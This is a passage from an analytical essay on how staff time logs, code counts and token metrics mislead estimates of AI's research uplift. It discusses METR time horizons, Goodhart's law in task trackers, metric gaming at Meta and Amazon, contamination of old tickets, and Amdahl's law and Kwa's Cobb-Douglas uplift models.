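Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, but they tested this on only five issues, all from one of METR's own code bases. A maintainer fixed one error in 5 minutes, and a contractor needed 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

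They also gave the issues to three AI models. The models did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. A time horizon therefore seems to reflect how long tasks take an outsider. If Mara's laboratory looks up its own staff's hours on METR's curve, it will overestimate what AI can do.

Multiplying every duration in the 100-ticket example by five shows how much this could matter. The AI still has an 8-hour horizon, and the last column still shows the staff's own hours.

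| Time logged by staff | Time for an outsider | Chance of success | Staff hours those tickets represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 60% | 36 |
| 4 hours | 20 hours | 31% | 37 |
| 40 hours | 200 hours | 6% | 23 |
| All | | | 97 |

A factor of five lowers the automatable share from 36% to about 17% of hours, and from 73% to 46% of tickets. A factor of 18 would lower it to under 8% of hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of five delays the forecast date by about eight months, because the horizon has to double 2.3 more times, and a factor of 18 delays it by about 15 months.

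But a constant factor may be the wrong correction for long tickets. In the two examples, the contractors needed 76 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers, perhaps because getting to know the code takes roughly the same time whatever the ticket's length. Adding an hour and a half to each ticket, instead of multiplying by five, reduces the automatable share only to about 33% of hours, because 90 minutes adds little to a 40-hour job. Two issues are too few to show which correction is right. The laboratory could learn more by asking a new employee to redo a few closed tickets of different lengths.

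The AI results in the comparison are also old, since they come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A current agent can search a whole code base in minutes, so it may be less like an outsider than those models were, but it still can't tell from the code which fixes the team tried last year and abandoned.

The difference between insiders and outsiders may explain part of a puzzling result from November 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff would take, that difference could account for a factor of 5 to 18. The remaining factor of about two to eight might come from messier work or from the way Naam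 converted the scores.

### Errors in the baseline times

METR's timings also have errors. In the 2025 study, 21 of the 169 task times were estimates, and the rest came only from successful attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and on many of the longest tasks most attempts failed. Leaving out the failures makes those tasks look shorter than they are, which makes AI look less capable.

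Kwa and colleagues had practical reasons for this choice. The contractors earned more by giving up on a task that was going badly and starting another, so failures were often a poor measure of how hard a task was. In the 50 recordings the researchers watched, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that task length was a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

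*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises another worry, that contractors had a financial reason to exaggerate task times. The contributor also repeated the analysis without the tasks whose times METR had estimated, and the trend hardly changed. One suggested reason was that AI had never completed most of those tasks, so errors in their times made little difference. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because models have since completed some of METR's hardest tasks, and Cotra points out that long tasks are more likely to have estimated times.

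In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how much these errors could matter. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The largest effect came from assuming that all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, which changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time barely changed in any of these cases.

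For the invented laboratory, a factor of 2.3 means an 8-hour horizon could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. Using the original durations, between 25% and 49% of hours would then be automatable. That range is wide for planning next month's work, but it shifts the forecast by only about four months in either direction.

The doubling time holds up better because an error that affects all tasks equally also affects all models equally. If every task really takes k times as long as METR thinks, every horizon H becomes kH, and

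log₂(kH) = log₂ k + log₂ H

If every recorded duration is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose a task recorded as t hours really takes t^1.1 hours. One-hour tasks are then correct, but ten-hour tasks really take 12.6 hours. Every log₂ H is multiplied by 1.1, which shortens a doubling time of 110 days to 100.

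Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for which people estimated completion times without doing the work. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on those problems, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. They suspect that the estimates were too low, especially for the easiest problems. That would make the weaker models' horizons look too short and later growth look faster than it was.

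If more skilled people took on the harder tasks in METR's data, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true horizon has been growing faster than METR's trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error without data on who attempted which tasks, and has asked METR to provide it.

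## Whether the records keep their meaning once AI is used and output is measured

If every baseline time is wrong by the same factor, the slope of the trend in time horizons doesn't change. Trends in work records can be distorted, however, because what a commit or a ticket represents can change from one year to the next. Suppose a laboratory merges twice as many lines of code this year as last year, but needs 1.5 times as many lines for the same function because AI agents now write most of its code. The laboratory has built only about a third more software (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33), and a forecast that assumes its software output doubles annually will be further off every year.

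Records can change meaning like this even when nobody tries to influence them, because people work differently with AI. They can also change because people know that someone is counting their output. A company that stops counting removes the second cause but not the first, so its commits still won't mean what they meant in 2022.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in an earlier period, but accounts differ on which period. The introduction to Anthropic's article compares current output with 2021 to 2025, while the body uses 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also gives 2024, Fortune (2026) gives "before 2025", and Kwa gives 2021 to 2024.

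Most of these baselines give the same result, because the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. Only a baseline that includes 2025, when output began to climb, would change it. For example, if output in 2025 was twice the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The body of the article describes the comparison in more detail, so 2024 is probably the right baseline.

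Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, and if so, the rise happened without anyone deliberately inflating the count.

The main change is that Claude now writes most of the lines. Its share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. Lines from all other sources therefore make up less than a fifth of the new total, or at most 1.6 times the 2024 level, while Claude's lines alone come to at least 6.4 times that level. These figures are rough because they apply one month's company-wide share to a typical engineer's quarter. Still, a thousand merged lines were good evidence in 2024 that somebody had spent a long time writing code, whereas in 2026 they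 may be the result of a short request and a review.

Even the 80% figure depends on what counts as code. Anthropic counts lines merged to production, whereas its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes the 90% claim and notes that the choice of what to include could make a big difference. This choice is awkward for a study of research, because much of a researcher's code is experimental and never reaches production.

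Commits have changed at least as much as lines of code. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about one billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. It would be wrong to infer that programmers had become fourteen times as productive, and a laboratory that uses its own commits as a fixed unit of work makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

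Logged hours also become harder to interpret when one person runs several agents at once. METR (2026) found that the staff member with the largest apparent time savings had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.52. If Mara supervises three agents for an hour and logs the hour on one ticket, the other two tickets appear to have taken no time. If she logs it on all three, the tracker shows three hours of work for one hour of her time.

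### Work that nobody would have done by hand

AI also changes which tasks people do. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. This work included dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand.

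The same people reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. When the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. Taking 27% of 59% suggests that about 16% of all their work was new. If pull requests had the same mix, about 27 of the 167 merged for every 100 before adoption would not have existed without AI. The remaining 140 or so would be the older kind of work, an increase of about 40%.

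These figures come from respondents' memories and their guesses about what they would have done without a tool they used every day. The answers weren't anonymous, and about half came from people who responded to posts on the company's Slack channels, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

Even a rough estimate of the share of AI-assisted work that is extra shows how such work inflates "hours saved". Suppose a laboratory's staff spent 25 hours on AI-assisted tasks that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The usual calculation gives a saving of 75 hours and a speedup of 4. If 27 of those 100 hours are for tasks nobody would have done by hand, the staff would have spent only 73 hours without AI, so AI freed 48 hours and the speedup is about 2.9.

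That correction goes too far if the extra work had value. People evidently thought it was worth the time it took with AI, about 7 of the 25 hours if AI sped up all the work equally, but not the 27 hours it would have taken by hand. If they judged correctly, the extra work was worth between 7 and 27 hours, and the total saving was between 55 and 75 hours.

The share could also be larger. It was about 47% for the employee whose pull requests METR examined, which would reduce the 75 hours to 28 before adding any value for the extra work. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 27%, because eight pull requests from one person are far too few to establish a rate.

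In research, the extra work may sometimes be the most valuable part, because an experiment that nobody would have bothered to run by hand can still produce a result that changes the next model. Anthropic's pre-training team used Claude Code mainly to build new features, and much of that work was running additional experiments.

### Goodhart's law in a task tracker

All of this can happen even if nobody cares about the figures. Once people do, Goodhart's law applies. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The AI safety theorists David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can appear in one team's task tracker.

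The regressional form arises because a measure is part signal and part noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. Suppose a manager collects the tickets that finished furthest under their estimates and presents them as AI's successes. The gap between estimate and logged time contains a real saving, but also any padding in the estimate. If the two are independent and roughly follow bell curves, then on average

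real saving above average = gap above average × Vₛ / (Vₛ + Vₚ)

where Vₛ is the variance of the real savings and Vₚ the variance of the padding. If the variances are equal, a ticket whose gap is ten hours larger than average reflects only about five hours of extra saving. Nobody has to pad on purpose for this to happen, because some engineers are just cautious. If padding makes AI look good, however, they have a reason to do more of it.

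Lines of code illustrate the extremal form, in which a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. For one METR employee, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the estimated time the day's tasks would have taken without AI. That relationship is useful for ordinary days, but an engineer who wants a higher count can have an agent generate 20,000 lines in a morning, and data from ordinary days can't show how much work those lines represent.

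The causal form can arise when a measure is correlated with something good but doesn't cause it. Teams that understand their work tend to log hours close to the plan. A manager who notices this may insist that everyone's hours match the plan. Staff can comply by entering the planned number, as Mara did with her four hours, which makes the logs match the plans without improving anyone's planning.

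In the adversarial form, people who know how the measure works exploit it. An engineer whose team counts pull requests can split one change into four. The count goes up and the average time per pull request goes down, so the team looks more productive and faster. Splitting tickets the same way would also make a forecast based on task length predict a larger automatable share, even though none of the work had become easier.

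### What staff did when companies counted

Companies began rewarding AI use before they had settled on a way to measure it. Fortune (2025) reported in July that employees who wanted a promotion in the Amazon division that includes Ring had to describe how they had used AI. By 2026 the usual measure was tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and people had started to call deliberately raising the count "tokenmaxxing".

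At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the number of AI tokens they used, which passed 60 trillion in total over 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their totals. It also reported that the highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the company average if that figure covers the same 30 days. Meta said the employee took the leaderboard down without being asked.

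Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy spending on tokens by saying that his best engineer used tokens worth as much as the engineer's salary and was 5 to 10 times as productive as a result. That may well be true of that engineer, but a colleague who leaves an agent doing pointless work overnight can reach the same token count, so the count alone doesn't show whether the work was useful.

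Amazon's staff behaved similarly, even though the company had said that token use wouldn't affect performance reviews. Several told the *Financial Times* that they thought managers were watching it anyway. Some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, and 404 Media spoke to one who had cheated after managers complained about the employee's low AI use. Amazon shut down the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use.

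These press accounts show that gaming happened, but not how common it was. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured it in *When Less Is More*, because they could read every query that employees of a Chinese medical-device company sent to an internal AI assistant. The company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month and fined repeat offenders about 2% of their monthly pay.

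The quota got people to try the tool. Only 14.8% had used it before the quota, and another 31.2% started in its first month. But 12% of users sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220, with a rush at the end of each month. Gong and colleagues found that 31% of the queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

The company later halved the quota, and its branches adopted the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. Switching cut monthly queries by 29 per employee, about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Useful queries hardly changed, but someone who saw only the total could have concluded that the company was giving up on AI. Among more than 500 sales employees, monthly sales rose by 7%. The branches didn't switch at random, but sales in the two groups had followed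 similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

This was a medical-device company with a fine attached to its quota, so the 31% shouldn't serve as an estimate for software engineers. Nearly all the documented gaming involves tokens and queries, and there is much less direct evidence that engineers split pull requests or pad estimates in response to AI targets. They may soon have more reason to split their work if they are judged on how often they deploy, since the easiest way to deploy ten times as often is to make each deployment smaller. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), summarising a *Business Insider* report, describes a system that tracks weekly deployments per engineer, with at least 25 teams expected to increase their output tenfold this year.

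Time entries can become targets too. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. A researcher who used those hours to study automation would partly measure the employers' rules.

### Past tasks as training data

To avoid both kinds of drift, a laboratory could take tickets from before AI agents arrived, restore the code to its state at the time, and test how many today's AI can complete. But AI developers train models on public code, issues and commits, so if the project is public, the fix may already be in the model's training data.

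Suppose a model remembers the fixes to 30% of the four-hour issues in a public project and can solve half of the others. It will complete 65% of them, which indicates an eight-hour time horizon on the invented laboratory's curve. On new four-hour issues it will complete only 50%, which indicates a four-hour horizon. A laboratory that relied on the old issues would therefore estimate a horizon twice as long as the real one.

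In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe a plan for this kind of test, which they registered before collecting any results. They will draw on more than 628,000 issues from 450 mature open-source projects. Each agent will get the issue's description and the code as it stood before the fix. It will not see later commits or have access to git, which would reveal them. To keep AI-written code out of the human sample, the researchers will use only commits from before 2021.

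These precautions stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test, but it may have already learned the answer in training. The agents run on GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, whose developers could have trained them on any public fix from before 2021. An earlier cutoff makes it less likely that AI helped write the human fixes, but it also gives those fixes more time to spread through public data. Training exposure matters less for the study's main purpose, comparing the quality of human and AI code, than it would for estimating what share of new work AI can do.

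One check is to compare a model's success on issues that people fixed before its training ended with its success on similar issues fixed afterwards. A large drop would suggest that the model had memorized some of the older fixes, although the later issues might be harder. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell when METR left out its public tasks, as we would expect if those tasks had leaked into the training data.

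Private tickets are safer if the laboratory hasn't trained the model on its own code. This gives laboratories another advantage over outside researchers, who mostly have to use public projects.

### What the safeguards repair

Keeping a fixed sample of older records solves the problem of shifting units. Four hours in a 2022 time log at least refers to one person's work, and nobody recorded it with a token leaderboard in mind. Older faults remain, since Mara would have entered her four hours in 2022 too. Records from 2024 might be old enough at Anthropic, where Claude wrote very little of the merged code before February 2025.

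The sample also goes out of date. Anthropic analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the share involving building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share involving design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. These are shares of AI use, not of all work, but they suggest how fast the mix of work can change. A sample from 2022 can show how much of that year's work AI could do now, but it has no tickets for newer kinds of work, such as supervising thirty agents.

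For current work, a laboratory could audit randomly chosen tickets. The auditor would ask how long each task really took, whether anyone would have done it without AI, and whether the code was still in use three months later. This should expose padded estimates, split pull requests and pointless tasks. Gong and colleagues found the gaming at the medical-device company by examining people's queries, which the company's headquarters hadn't done before it changed the quota. They used a language model to sort the queries, and its labels closely matched human readers' labels in a check of 1,000, so an audit needn't be slow.

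An audit of tickets needs a large enough sample. If 27% of tickets are for work that nobody would have done without AI, an audit of 50 will usually put the share between 15% and 39%, and an audit of 200 between 21% and 33%. The auditor also has to rely on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI, and will miss work that left no ticket.

Keeping the measures out of pay decisions is easy and removes an obvious reason to cheat. Amazon's experience suggests that promising to do this is not enough, because staff who think their managers can see a ranking will act as if it counts. It would be better to send the records to a research team and give managers only totals for large groups, though staff would still have to trust this arrangement. Such safeguards make no difference where nobody was gaming the records, as Anthropic says of its own code.

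Amazon has since moved the other way. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a new guideline for engineers that stresses outcomes over tools. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the accompanying memo on counts of tokens, AI adoption and code changes: "we are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are". The memo still allows engineers to use the counts with care when thinking about their careers, but doesn't make clear whether they affect formal reviews. Amazon also asks engineers to document where AI doesn't help them, and treats these cases as findings without faulting the engineers. Such notes would be very useful for estimating the share of work AI could automate, if engineers believe they can write them safely.

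Using several measures with different weaknesses makes one inflated count less likely to mislead. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, DeLong quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who found that coders created or edited almost 300% more files, submitted 150% more work for review and made 30% more full releases, with no increase in downloads. On average, each submission therefore covered about 1.6 times as many files as before, and each release about 1.9 times as many submissions. Someone who counted only files would have reported an almost fourfold increase in output.

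These figures don't show which of them is closest to the truth. Release counts may understate the gain if each release now contains more, and downloads depend on how much software people want. Different measures can also share a weakness, such as being open to inflation. Amazon has adopted "normalised deployments", which track whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate than a token count, but agents can still raise the number of deployments by making each one smaller.

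The same weakness affects Amazon's main defence of its metrics, that AI use has correlated well with the results the company wants. AI may be the reason, but strong teams may also adopt new tools sooner. If "results" include code changes, agents also raise both measured AI use and measured results. Amazon advises managers to check whether the teams in the top tenth for AI use deliver correspondingly more. That is a sensible test if managers judge delivery by what customers gain, but Amazon turned to counting tokens and code changes partly because customer benefits arrive late and are hard to trace to one team.

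## Whether times for separate tasks can be added up

Even if an audit corrected every ticket at Mara's laboratory, somebody would still have to combine the tickets into a figure for the whole job. The usual method is to add them. If there are nᵢ tasks of kind i, each taking tᵢ hours by hand, and AI makes them fᵢ times as fast, then

hours with AI = Σ nᵢ × tᵢ ÷ fᵢ

This sum is only right if the decomposition assumption holds. It has four parts:

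- The tasks are separable, so the time one takes and its chance of success don't depend on who did the others.
- Their mix stays fixed, so people do as many of each kind with AI as they would without it.
- Handing a task over costs nothing, or fᵢ already includes the cost.
- The rest of the job is unaffected, so the tasks people keep take as long and are worth as much as before.

No real job meets all four conditions exactly, so a forecaster needs to know how large the resulting errors are and whether they make AI look more or less useful than it is.

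### One eight-hour task or eight one-hour tasks

On the invented laboratory's curve, with H = 8 hours and b = 0.6, AI has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour ticket. Suppose somebody had entered the same work as eight one-hour tickets. For each ticket, log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or 86%. A forecaster adding up hours would then expect AI to complete 6.9 of the eight hours instead of 4. But if the job is useless unless all eight pieces work, and their successes are independent, the chance that AI will finish it is 0.858⁸, or 29%.

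The 29% chance of completing all eight one-hour tickets is lower than the 50% chance of completing the undivided ticket, which suggests that a long task differs from a series of separate short ones. To complete eight one-hour steps half the time, AI could fail only 8% of them, compared with 14% of the stand-alone tickets. Perhaps it repairs about two fifths of its failures later in the job. A test that fails in the sixth hour can expose a mistake from the second while AI can still fix it, but AI can't go back to a ticket that has been closed.

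The failures may also be linked. If the same weakness causes failures on all eight pieces, AI could complete all of them up to 86% of the time. Some link of this kind is plausible because repeated attempts at one task in METR's data mostly all passed or all failed, although different tasks may not behave like repeated attempts. The curve can't distinguish between these explanations.

Recovery from mistakes also matters for the trend in time horizons. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One reader replied that junior developers who handle multiweek tasks well can't necessarily guide a million-line project for years. This is a good objection if longer jobs require different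 skills rather than more of the same ones.

Splitting looks better when a person checks each piece. Suppose again that checking takes a quarter of the time the work would take by hand, and that people redo whatever fails. The undivided ticket then takes two hours to check and, on average, four hours to repair. The eight small ones also take two hours to check but average only 1.1 hours to repair, so the total is almost three hours less.

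But somebody has to specify eight pieces instead of one and join the results. If each of the seven extra handovers takes more than about 25 minutes, splitting the ticket takes more time than it saves. For a routine migration of eight scripts, five minutes per handover might be enough. Nobody could have split Mara's ticket about the jumping loss on Monday, because she didn't know until Wednesday that her first idea was wrong.

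### Leaving several steps to AI

A person can also hand over several steps together and check only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps and call such a run of AI steps a chain. Its expected cost in human time is

v ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where v is the time to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the AI's chance of success on one step. If the result is wrong, the person has the AI try the whole chain again.

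Their main example has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Someone comparing the steps one at a time would do A and B by hand and give only C to AI, for a total of 35.4. Giving AI all three steps brings the total to 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The plan with the lowest total therefore gives AI a step at which it fails 70% of the time. Doing B by hand would break the chain, and the person would also have to do A or check it separately.

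The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two easy steps each take 8 units of time by hand or 6 to check when AI does them, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Two harder steps are best left to people, at 6 units each. If the easy and hard steps alternate, using AI saves no time on any step, and the job takes 28 units. If the two easy steps come together, a person can check them both at once, which brings their expected time to 12.2 units and the total to 24.2. Simply adding up task times would give the same forecast for both orders.

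Adding up times for separate tasks would also miss sudden changes. When the easy steps are next to each other, raising AI's success rate on them from 50% to 60% changes nothing, because doing both by hand is still faster. At about 61%, using AI for both becomes faster, so both steps switch to AI at once. A laboratory could therefore see little effect from several new models and a large effect from the next, even if the models improved at a steady rate.

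These examples probably make chains look too attractive for research. In them, each new attempt has the same independent chance of success, and a failed attempt uses up only the person's time. But if the 30% for step B means that AI can always do 30% of such jobs and never the rest, retrying won't help. A research attempt may also use up another 20-hour test run.

Demirer and colleagues find the patterns their model predicts. Steps that AI performs tend to come next to each other, and AI is more likely to perform a given step in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring ones. Among jobs with the same number of steps suited to AI, those where the steps are scattered use AI for fewer of them. These findings are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of the O\*NET tasks. But the patterns also appear in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

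Work records could help show the order in which tasks are done, because they have time stamps. O\*NET doesn't give the order of an occupation's tasks, whereas ticket histories might show that data cleaning usually comes just before an evaluation run. A laboratory that keeps only total hours per category loses this information.

### When the remaining work changes

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, the qualities of the parts multiply, so one bad part can ruin the product. The theory is named after the brittle rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although most of the shuttle was working. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on each of the others and do them better.

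Suppose Mara spends two hours on each of four parts of a project. The quality of each part is proportional to the time she spends on it, and the project's value is proportional to the product of the four qualities. AI then takes over one part and does it as well as she did. If we add up the times, we would predict that she can finish 1.33 times as many projects. But if she instead spends all eight hours on the other three parts of this project, each becomes 1.33 times as good, and the project becomes 1.33³ ≈ 2.4 times as valuable. Even if AI did its part only half as well as she did, the project would be worth about 1.2 times as much as before.

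The gain of 2.4 assumes that quality rises in proportion to the time she spends. If quality rises only with the square root of that time, the gain is 1.5, and for a routine migration extra time may not improve quality at all. The theory fits best where attention is scarce and mistakes are expensive, such as choosing the settings for a large training run.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that simple averages of how much of each task AI can do overstate how many workers it will displace. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans writes that once AI reviews the documents, the remaining tenth of a lawyer's job may grow to fill the day, or there may be fewer lawyers, depending on demand and on how firms redesign the job. He also describes a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and debugging, then spends the time saved refining a tool they enjoy working on. The engineer's job changes a lot, but their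 hours and pay stay almost the same.

Some critics doubt that a job is a set of tasks. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying that the number of radiologists was growing even though he knew of no identified task at which they still beat AI. Narayanan suspects that most people couldn't divide their own job into well-defined tasks that, once automated, would automate the whole job, and that they find the idea plausible mainly for jobs they don't understand. Charles Jones (2026), in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the more conventional answer that radiologists do more than read scans. Licensing rules may also protect radiologists' jobs, so the example doesn't settle how far research can be divided into separate tasks.

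Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* distinguishes strong bundles of tasks from weak ones. A 2013 study gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, but the US government projects that their numbers will grow by 5% over a decade, while the numbers of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fall by 6%. Clerks record transactions, which another person or a program can take over, whereas accountants apply the law to a particular client and are responsible for the result. One trait of a strong bundle is that nobody can predict which task will be needed next. By that standard, updating evaluation scripts is a weak bundle and working out why a model's loss jumped is a strong one, even if the tickets for both list similar activities.

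### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share s of it f times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − s, and the faster part takes s/f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole program, also applies to research work. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 8 times as fast, the work takes 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the old time, so it goes 1.54 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the work would go only 1.67 times as fast.

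Under Amdahl's law, the mix of work stays fixed, so the researcher finishes more projects but uses the same amount of code in each. Total code output therefore rises in line with the number of projects, to at most 1.67 times its earlier level. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code far exceeds that limit. Either its staff now write much more code for each piece of research, or nearly four fifths of the lines are padding.

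Output also depends on how many hours people work, so it can rise by more or less than their speed does. People produce 8 times as much code if they code 4 times as fast for twice as many hours, or 16 times as fast for half as many. Someone who knows only that output rose eightfold therefore can't assume that f = 8 in Amdahl's law.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work backwards from the eightfold rise to researchers' uplift. His estimate of 2.8 comes from the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to combine two inputs:

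research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is again the coding share before AI. In this model, extra code always helps, but with diminishing returns. If β is 0.4 and other work doesn't change, doubling the code multiplies research output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, and eight times as much code multiplies it by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Kwa got 2.8 by using β = 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

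The 2.3 from the Cobb-Douglas model is much higher than the 1.54 from Amdahl's law, although both calculations assume that coding takes 40% of researchers' time and becomes 8 times as fast. The results differ because in the Cobb-Douglas model researchers still spend 40% of their time coding and find worthwhile uses for the extra code, while in Amdahl's law extra code is useless without a matching increase in everything else.

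Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two are like left and right shoes, and at σ = 1 the model becomes Cobb-Douglas. If g is how much faster coding has become, the uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. Kwa doesn't know g, so for each σ he finds the value of g that would raise code output eightfold if researchers divided their time optimally. The table uses β = 0.5.

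| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes. When code is a poor substitute for other work, people shift their time away from coding, so only a very large coding speedup can explain the extra code. That speedup also frees a lot of time. Kwa considers a speedup above 23x or a coding share below 17% implausible, and therefore rules out values of σ below 0.5.

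He points out that the stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels when output is about e², or 7.4, times the old level. If code output reached 20 times the old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 with σ = 0.5 and 6.0 with σ = 2. The method could therefore become less informative as AI improves.

His last model separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI speeds up less. If low-stakes coding becomes 8 times as fast, for example, high-stakes coding becomes only twice as fast. For plausible mixes of the two, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

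### The equal-quality assumption

All of these figures treat a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from before 2025. If coding's share is 50%, the uplift stays above 2 as long as the real increase in code is more than fourfold, which is half the eightfold figure. If the share is 40%, the real increase has to be more than 5.7-fold, so the uplift drops below 2 if the eightfold figure overstates the increase by a factor of more than about 1.4.

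METR's early trial suggests that this could easily happen, since its estimate that AI makes code 1.83 times as wordy has a confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa thinks wordier code explains a factor of two at most. Output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times, and AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began.

Another problem, besides wordiness, is that Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. People may also code more because AI has made coding fun, which would violate the model's assumption that they divide their time to get the most research done.

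Nate Rush, also at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much based on one measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas model then gives an uplift of 1.6 with a 50% coding share and 1.4 with a 40% share. Rush also worries that Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months, because that group can change.

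Kwa's estimate of 2.8 could also be too low, because he assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.2. His conclusion that the uplift is probably above 2 is reasonable, but it relies on judgments about code quality that outsiders can't check. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after AI, and what share of a sample of merged code they still use.

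### Weak links

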